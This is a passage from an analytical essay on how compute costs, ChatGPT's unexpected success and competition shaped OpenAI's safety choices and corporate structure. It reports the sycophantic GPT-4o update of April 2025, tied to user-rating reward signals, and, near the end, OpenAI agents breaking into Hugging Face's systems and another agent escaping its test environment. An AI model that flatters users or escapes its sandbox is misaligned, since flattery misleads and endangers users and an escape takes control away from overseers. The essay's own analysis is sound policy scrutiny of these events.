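As the partnership cost Microsoft more, the company demanded more from OpenAI. In 2022 Nadella complained to colleagues that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the following year, and he called for a new agreement that would also give it OpenAI's technical know-how. In early 2023 he texted Altman that "sooner is best" for offering paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and a couple of weeks later he asked how many people had signed up. This is direct evidence that Microsoft pressed OpenAI for revenue,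 but weaker evidence that the pressure changed anything, because OpenAI was already selling access to its models and had its own bills to pay.

Microsoft's investment also limited OpenAI's freedom to give its technology away. Nadella said that access to the technology was central to his willingness to invest, and Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to commercialise it, although OpenAI kept the right to do so itself. But OpenAI's leaders had already planned to become more secretive. While Musk was still involved, Sutskever told him that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup". Cost may have brought the change forward, but it was not the only reason for it.

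The best example of money changing a safety commitment is what happened to the Charter's promise to join forces with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, made preserving that promise his top demand during negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, he found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to the article, Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he does not remember this.

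That provision had little to do with corporate form. It was a contract term that a pure nonprofit could also have accepted if it needed Microsoft's computers badly enough. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had never refused a request to approve a major transaction. The approval right may have been harmless, or OpenAI may never have asked for anything Microsoft would refuse.

### A fifth of the compute for safety

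Compute has been scarce inside OpenAI as well. In May 2025 OpenAI said that it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and that it had to limit how much they used its systems and run them slowly. During a shortage, chips used for safety experiments are unavailable for serving customers or training the next model.

In 2023, OpenAI set up the superalignment team, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, potentially worth more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

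The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

Some of the gap could arise because the pledge was a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, while the reported share may be of a larger, later total. But if compute grew at the same average rate as OpenAI's computing bill since 2017, a fifth of the 2023 amount would still have been about 9 percent of the total a year later, several times the share the team members described.

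Scarcity explains why some team at OpenAI had to get less compute than it wanted, but not why the safety team fell short by a factor of ten or more. Managers had to rank safety work against everything else, and with the same number of chips but different priorities, OpenAI could have kept the promise by training a smaller model or delaying a product. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests OpenAI benefited from making it even though it never delivered the compute.

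### A cost that OpenAI partly chose

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it was unusually frank about the source of its costs, writing that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". Sutskever's plan of July 2017 had already called for the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Those ambitions are expensive, and a laboratory can do useful safety research without them, for instance by studying smaller models or ones that others have built. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also succeeded with cheaper models, which suggests that the cost of strong AI was never entirely fixed.

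OpenAI's defenders can reply that a laboratory far behind the leaders would have little say in how AGI turns out. Musk made this point in 2018, when he gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in resources. This is a serious reply, but it makes the decision to race Google the explanation, rather than the price of chips. If OpenAI had been content to come third, it would not have had to find billions of dollars, even with chips at the same price.

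OpenAI's estimate of the money it needs has also grown along with the money available. In 2017 Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI, and in 2019 the company estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion in all. Microsoft alone then invested $13 billion. If the need had been fixed, fundraising should have eased at that point. OpenAI now expects to spend five times its 2019 estimate on computing in a single year. Investment is partly a cause of these rising costs, because each round pays for bigger models and more users, which then require more spending.

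OpenAI's need for money also left open the terms on which it would raise it. In 2017 and early 2018 the founders considered a cryptocurrency sale, a merger with Tesla and a company under Musk's control, all in response to the same shortage. These options would have led to very different OpenAIs. The founders also talked about getting rival governments to bid against each other to fund them, according to Farrow and Marantz, though Brockman says he was not serious. The cost of compute made it likely that OpenAI would turn to investors, but who would control it depended on bargaining among a few people.

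The profit cap is the clearest case. Microsoft invested $13 billion under a cap that a January 2023 memo to its board put at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. California Insider reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Investors were evidently willing to put in billions under a cap. They may have become less willing as the sums grew and rivals offered ordinary shares, which is roughly what OpenAI says happened. But for someone who invested at the 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a sevenfold cap would begin to matter only once OpenAI was worth about $6 trillion, ignoring dilution. Ordinary investors do not usually require the promise of a higher return than that. The wish for a simpler structure that people could easily value and trade seems a more plausible reason to drop the caps than the expected return alone.

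Cost explains even less about the plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's December 2024 post objected that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of those who would finance the mission, which is an argument about whose interests should count. It did not say that investors required the change. Not for Private Gain pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the governance safeguards were important to the mission, and asked why they had become obstacles a year later. OpenAI went on to raise the largest funding round in its history with the nonprofit still in control.

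## The unexpected success of ChatGPT

OpenAI had been selling access to its models for more than two years before it had a hit. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes documents in which the company expected to take in just under $30 million in 2022 and lose $544.5 million. On 30 November 2022, it released ChatGPT as a free chatbot on the web. Three years later, 800 million people were using it every week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, calls ChatGPT a "slapdash demonstration" that made OpenAI a "surprise tech juggernaut". On this view, OpenAI became a consumer company because ChatGPT was unexpectedly popular with consumers.

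### A demonstration meant to last a month

ChatGPT began in early 2022 as a way to improve OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and a team thought conversations would supply the constant feedback needed to train a better model. The first testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the right data. Greg Brockman told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot was almost a last resort, and that he had not known whether it would work.

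OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", said it wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and offered prizes for useful feedback. The technology was not especially new. One participant in the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* recalled that the underlying model had been out for months and that its test scores looked much the same. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the podcast BG2Pod that it was free because OpenAI planned to wind it down after a month.

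Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

OpenAI's behaviour supports the story that ChatGPT's success was unexpected. A company expecting a hit would have arranged enough servers and a way to charge users, and OpenAI had neither. There is still some reason for caution, because executives may enjoy telling such a story and OpenAI was raising a large sum when it launched ChatGPT, though it says the timing was a coincidence.

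The nonprofit's board did not expect a hit either, because nobody had told it about the launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, then a director, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). She repeated this under oath in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). California Insider reported that another director, Shivon Zilis, also testified that OpenAI had not told the board beforehand. Both women have reasons to criticise Altman, since Toner voted to dismiss him and Zilis has four children with Musk, but their accounts agree.

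Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, responded to Toner in a 2024 statement quoted in Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X*. He said a review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development, but this did not address her claim about the launch.

Toner saw the silence as part of a pattern of secrecy. It would also make sense if managers thought the launch was minor, and many of OpenAI's safety staff missed the launch too. Either way, the directors never had the chance to consider stopping the most important release in the company's history, though they had the legal power to do so.

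### From users to growth targets

The surge changed OpenAI's daily work. The service kept crashing, and Altman said at the time that each exchange with ChatGPT cost the company "single-digit cents" in computing. In an interview that Willison excerpted, Turley recalled something like a panic attack over the need for subscriptions, because OpenAI was constantly taking the chatbot offline. He settled on $20 a month after posting a short survey on the chat service Discord.

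On this account, OpenAI introduced subscriptions to ration a scarce service. That explains why it moved so quickly better than why it decided to charge at all. Altman had already written in December 2022 that OpenAI would "have to monetize it somehow at some point", as Bove noted in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (2023), and Microsoft was also pressing for paid subscriptions.

Once people were paying for ChatGPT, OpenAI had a reason to count its users, and in early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used it each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. Researchers were used to judging a system by whether it impressed people, and some asked why it would matter if anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

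Early model upgrades made ChatGPT usage surge, but several employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati that later gains in intelligence did not seem to matter to most users. That gives a team that has to increase usage good reason to work on the chatbot's personality instead.

The table shows how fast the business grew. Altman announced the user figures for 2023 and 2024. The annualised revenue for 2023 to 2025 comes from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer.

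| Period | ChatGPT users | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 million in the first five days | just under $30 million, projected for the year |
| Late 2023 | 100 million a week | $2 billion, annualised |
| Late 2024 | 300 million a week | $6 billion, annualised |
| Late 2025 | 800 million a week | more than $20 billion, annualised |
| Late 2026 | more than 1.2 billion a week | about $50 billion, annualised |

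In the latest count, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly active users, and more than 100 million users, or about one in twelve, were paying, according to the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had not grown for two months, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

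Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a much higher figure of almost $70 billion in late September, and said it had risen by more than 70 percent since the start of July. If that growth was steady, OpenAI would have taken in nearly $14 billion over the quarter. Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026) reported only that quarterly revenue had passed $10 billion for the first time, which fits the lower figure better. Not all of this revenue comes from ChatGPT, since OpenAI also sells to businesses and software developers.

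### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon complained that the chatbot was absurdly sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with whatever they said. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

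OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a new signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

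Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 3 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The frank answer wins by 7.5 to 5.4 if popularity counts for a tenth of the total, but loses by 7 to 5.5 if it counts for half. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It did conclude that its changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, and it thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

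OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a release, and none of them stopped the sycophantic update. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, not with ordinary users who enjoy praise. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before the release, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

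OpenAI admitted that it had launched the update because of positive signals from users and that "this was the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, even when the numbers looked good.

The warning sounds much clearer in the New York Times investigation. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version, known internally as HH, had stood out in testing partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users. According to three employees, that team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its review that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then OpenAI's leaves out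 the most damaging part.

The withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI said it had restored a version with more balanced responses, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them.

The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. A study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more relevant to the growth measures. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, but the finding still makes frequent use poor evidence that the product is doing someone good.

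In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and handled distressed users better. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley sent staff a message labelled "Code Orange", warning that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to four employees.

OpenAI used user ratings directly in training. The evidence on daily return rates shows only that they helped OpenAI choose between finished versions, and nobody has shown that the 5 percent target changed how it trained a model. OpenAI also released GPT-5 knowing that it would flatter people less, so it did not always put growth first. But in April 2025 it followed favourable numbers from users despite a specific warning from its own experts.

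### Why this cause is easiest to separate from legal form

The cost of compute rose over years, and OpenAI changed its legal form partly in response, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. ChatGPT, by contrast, became a success within a week. This was more than three and a half years after OpenAI created the capped-profit company, a year before the board dismissed Altman and almost three years before the recapitalisation. OpenAI had the same legal form, directors and chief executive the week before the launch and the week after, so none of them can explain what changed over the next few weeks.

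The surprise of ChatGPT's success matters as much as the timing. The staff's guesses make it unlikely that managers expected a huge consumer business when they chose the 2019 structure. If they had, they might have chosen the structure with that business in mind, and the two would then share a cause.

However, ChatGPT's influence can be separated from other causes only for a short period. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, and OpenAI was already testing GPT-4, which would have attracted customers even without ChatGPT. OpenAI began turning to subscriptions before the investment, but it started measuring its audience at about the time Microsoft's money arrived, so investors' expectations may have contributed to that decision.

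After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than the company had forecast. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million that year and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2023, its revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year. The capped-profit company had existed since 2019 and had never come close to that rate before.

OpenAI's treatment of emotional attachment also changed. From 2020 its models powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users fell in love with theirs. Staff argued over whether this was too risky. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for adult content. In mid-October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it.

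OpenAI was a capped-profit company on both occasions. In between, it acquired hundreds of millions of users, some of whom complained that their chatbot had become cold. This suggests that users' complaints influenced OpenAI, but it isn't conclusive, because the recapitalisation was only two weeks away and OpenAI was also planning to verify users' ages. Altman also said that the company had reduced the serious mental health problems.

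### What the launch cannot explain

OpenAI wanted a business well before ChatGPT succeeded. In October 2020, the engineer whose account appears in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* joined the company's existing group for turning research into products. Turley arrived in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. Former employees told Kahn that the pressure to work on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment in 2019, partly because those models had immediate commercial uses.

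They also said that OpenAI had a commercial motive, apart from its stated fear of misuse, for keeping its best models private and selling access to them. OpenAI began doing this before ChatGPT, so the launch cannot have caused it. ChatGPT is a much better explanation for the size of OpenAI's consumer business and its interest in how often people come back.

The 2019 structure may also be what allowed OpenAI to exploit its luck. A pure nonprofit could have charged $20 a month, but it could not have offered Microsoft a share of future profits for $10 billion. Altman testified that after ChatGPT "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the public (Lopatto, 2026). Without that money, OpenAI might have kept ChatGPT small, struggled with repeated crashes, or shut it down after a month as planned. But the structure alone was not enough, since before ChatGPT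 it had produced a business with only $30 million in revenue.

Other companies could have launched a chatbot first. Google had one called LaMDA but hesitated to release it for fear that misuse would damage its reputation. Google's laboratory DeepMind had decided against releasing another, Sparrow, for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Google is an ordinary corporation, answerable to shareholders, with far more money than OpenAI, so if the profit motive were enough to make a company release a chatbot, Google should have done it first.

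Anthropic also held back. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology widely known. Anthropic was then a public benefit corporation, without OpenAI's nonprofit parent or cap on investors' returns. OpenAI had the stricter legal form but launched first, the opposite of what an explanation based on corporate form would predict.

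Anthropic held back, yet by July 2026 its annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to figures that Mills cites. Its strength was in selling to businesses. A laboratory can evidently become an enormous company without a surprise consumer hit of its own. But Anthropic's growth does not show what would have happened without ChatGPT, because its customers had already seen what a chatbot could do.

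## Competition from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek

Google and Anthropic had both built chatbots before ChatGPT came out, and both had released one by the end of March 2023. OpenAI has faced serious rivals ever since. Many people think this competition makes OpenAI test its models more quickly and release them more often, because it would otherwise lose customers, researchers and investors to a company that did. This explanation doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to be greedy, and a charity that wanted to remain a leading AI developer would face the same choice.

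### Why neither company will wait alone

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model nearly ready, and each can release it now or test it for two more months. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with A's score first.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather both test (3 each) than both rush (1 each). But if B tests, A can get 4 instead of 3 by rushing to release first. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing too and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

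Whether a promise to test is enough depends on how much a company gains by releasing first. If releasing first scored only 2, perhaps because an untested model might cause a scandal, A would test as long as it trusted B to do the same, so a credible promise would be enough. With the scores in the table, a promise would not be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it. A regulator could solve that problem with a fine worth 2 points for releasing early. Testing would then beat releasing early by 3 to 2 if the other company tests, and by 0 to −1 if it rushes.

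OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, called for collective action among the leading AI companies, along with government measures to "shift incentives". A company that felt trapped in a race would ask for such measures, but so would one that wanted credit for caution without slowing down. OpenAI's responses to its rivals' moves are therefore better evidence than its proposals.

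### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference (Fortune, 2024). Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google.

The launch was also the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for checking whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, testers squeezed these checks into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressed to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

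OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators standing by in several cities. In April it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. But the same team member said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

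Some of OpenAI's testing took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), outside testers looked for dangerous behaviour from early March until late June, more than a month after the model's public release.

The argument that Google caused the rush relies on the timing of Google's conference. None of the employees in the Post's account blamed the conference. Even if it did determine the launch date, it hardly forced OpenAI to rush, because Google holds it every spring and announces the date well ahead. OpenAI could have started testing earlier, or launched a week later and lost some publicity. Fortune still called OpenAI's existing model, GPT-4, the gold standard, although several rivals said they had matched it on some tests. It seems more likely that OpenAI, as the leader, chose when to launch than that competition kept it from waiting.

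### DeepSeek and the return of open models

Altman was much more explicit about the effect of DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. A week later Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response, meaning it would release some models sooner.

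DeepSeek also put pressure on OpenAI to be less secretive. At the end of January, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source was not their top priority. In his letter to staff that May, which OpenAI published, he said the company wanted to "open source very capable models". In August it released two models that anyone could download and run, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It had postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests.

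Competition therefore made OpenAI more open, at least for a while. No one would have expected this from the cost of compute or ChatGPT's success. Legal form does not explain it either, since OpenAI was a capped-profit company throughout. But the effect was limited, because OpenAI kept its best models proprietary.

### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days to examine a new model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, who said testing had become less thorough as well as shorter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

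News reports agree that competition led OpenAI to shorten its safety tests, but they name different rivals. City AM named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasised open models such as DeepSeek's, so the link to any particular rival looks like the journalists' interpretation. Competition in general is still a better explanation than OpenAI's legal form, which was the same when it spent six months testing GPT-4 and when it spent days testing GPT-4's successors. But in between, OpenAI also gained hundreds of millions of users and lost about half its safety researchers, and either change could have shortened the tests.

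OpenAI gave a technical explanation four days after the newspaper's story. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. This is partly convincing, because a modest update needs less checking than a new model, but it doesn't explain why people who did the tests thought the tests had become less thorough.

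OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model that lacks comparable ones and could help cause "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to back that up, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

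The reasoning behind the clause is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's strict safeguards protect almost nobody and inconvenience honest customers. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

The conditions don't let OpenAI simply match the least careful company, but they still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a reckless rival's rate 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be more protective than the rival, so only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it. If every company adopted the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards just above those of the least careful company.

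A less noticeable part of the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether safeguards are good enough for a release, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. A reckless rival can therefore affect an ordinary release decision, and this part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that it did.

The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened them in response. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its new model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model needed stronger safeguards.

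### Code orange and code red

The best evidence that rivals influenced OpenAI is two internal alarms from late 2025, because they were instructions to staff at the time rather than explanations given afterwards.

In the "code orange" of October, Nick Turley warned that a safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users and was under intense competitive pressure, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI had just cut back the chatbot's flattery, introduced parental controls and begun nudging people who had been chatting for very long stretches. Turley's warning accompanied a goal of 5 percent more daily users and was a reminder that unhappy users could go elsewhere. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some restrictions. The effects of competition are hard to separate from those of OpenAI's habit of counting users. A company without rivals could still chase growth, but it would have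 less to fear from users who found its chatbot cold.

Altman declared the "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on many standard tests. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote to staff, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). He had warned them the week before to expect "rough vibes" and temporary economic headwinds. He now wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. He also promised a new reasoning model within a week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

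Google was far behind OpenAI but gaining quickly. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and its lead was larger than the difference between those figures because many people who use a chatbot in a given month don't use it every week. Web traffic is easier to compare. The analytics firm SimilarWeb estimated that ChatGPT's website had 5.84 billion visits in November, down from about 6 billion in October, while Gemini's had 1.35 billion, up 14 percent (Fortune, 2025).

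Altman postponed several other projects to free people for work on ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) listed AI agents for health and shopping, a personal assistant called Pulse, and advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI was already testing.

Competition led OpenAI to delay advertising, one of its most commercial plans, five weeks after the recapitalisation removed the caps on investors' returns. If removing the caps had made OpenAI more eager for quick revenue, advertising should have been among the last plans it delayed. But a patient shareholder might have made the same decision, since adverts are worth little if the audience leaves, so the delay did not sacrifice profit to the mission. OpenAI later went ahead with advertising.

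Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red before, whenever it wanted staff to drop lesser tasks and concentrate on one goal. The name is therefore weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it seems, but the goal and date of this code red both suggest that it was a response to Google.

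### The contest for business customers

Anthropic has been the stronger rival in selling to businesses, particularly those that want AI to write software. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported that credit card data from March 2026 suggested OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. Card payments are an imperfect measure because large companies usually pay by invoice, but revenue figures also suggest a shift toward Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was about $65 billion in July 2026, while OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November, despite a far larger consumer audience.

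OpenAI responded by pushing harder to sell to businesses and planning to nearly double its staff to 8,000 within the year. The companies also compete for government work, including at the Pentagon.

Competition explains changes in OpenAI's products better than changes in its testing. A business can tell within weeks whether a model writes good code, and it will switch if a rival's is better. It also has reason to care about security, because a breach could ruin it. But no customer can easily check whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition for business customers therefore rewards work on coding and security but not testing for risks like this.

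### Competition as a reason for the new form

OpenAI has also cited competition as a reason for changing its corporate form. In the May 2025 letter, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He added that public benefit corporations had become standard for rivals such as Anthropic and xAI.

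The caps were meant to stop investors from keeping almost all of an enormous fortune, which a company is most likely to make if it dominates the market. With many competitors, no company is likely to make that much, so the public has less need of the caps. But the caps are then also less likely to cost investors anything, which weakens the argument for bothering to remove them.

Competition for money also helps explain how OpenAI changed. Investors who could buy ordinary shares in a rival had little reason to accept OpenAI's unusual ones. When the recapitalisation closed, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the new structure would make it easier to raise money for compute, according to a write-up by the OpenAI Forum, the company's events programme. He said this could decide whether OpenAI drove technological change or was "just one of the companies doing so".

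If that is right, competition quickened OpenAI's pace through the new corporate form. Rivals made it harder to raise money on unusual terms, so OpenAI adopted ordinary shares, and the money paid for a faster pace. Blaming the recapitalisation for that pace would be partly right, but would leave out the competition that led to it. Competition would explain only the removal of the caps on investors' returns, however, because the nonprofit stayed in control.

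### Pressure that OpenAI helped to create

Much of this competition began as a response to OpenAI. Google declared its own "code red" in 2022 because of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model.

The pressure was still real. By December 2025 OpenAI could not undo the release of ChatGPT, and users who preferred Gemini 3 did not care who had started the race. Competition can therefore explain what OpenAI did that month. It explains much less well how the company got into that position, which was partly a result of OpenAI's own earlier decisions.

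How much OpenAI did to start the chatbot race depends on what rivals would have done without ChatGPT. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that his company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to Goldman, but that it still had too many problems at the time. If Pichai is right, OpenAI brought the race forward by months and would soon have faced a powerful competitor anyway. He has an obvious reason to suggest that Google was never far behind, but Google already had the technology, so a delay of many years seems unlikely.

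OpenAI also wanted to lead before most of these rivals existed, and they put pressure on it only because it had chosen to stay ahead. Its 2018 Charter said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter also gave OpenAI a way to leave a race, by promising to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", according to the text held by ETO Agora, a database of AI policy documents.

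The events of 2026 are a harder test, because OpenAI did wait alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. In September OpenAI paused again after another agent escaped its test environment, at what it later called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has waited too, saying on 30 November that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

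The payoff table alone doesn't explain why both companies paused. One explanation is that the payoffs had changed. By 2026 the danger was no longer hypothetical, and another break-in could have hurt OpenAI more than losing a few weeks. The pauses were also short and mostly affected training, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Even so, the pauses make it harder to believe that competition prevented OpenAI from testing GPT-4o for a second week in 2024, when it had a stronger lead and far less at stake.

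OpenAI's leaders insist that companies cannot slow down for long on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that week, said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If he is right, even an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out China, the biggest competitor.

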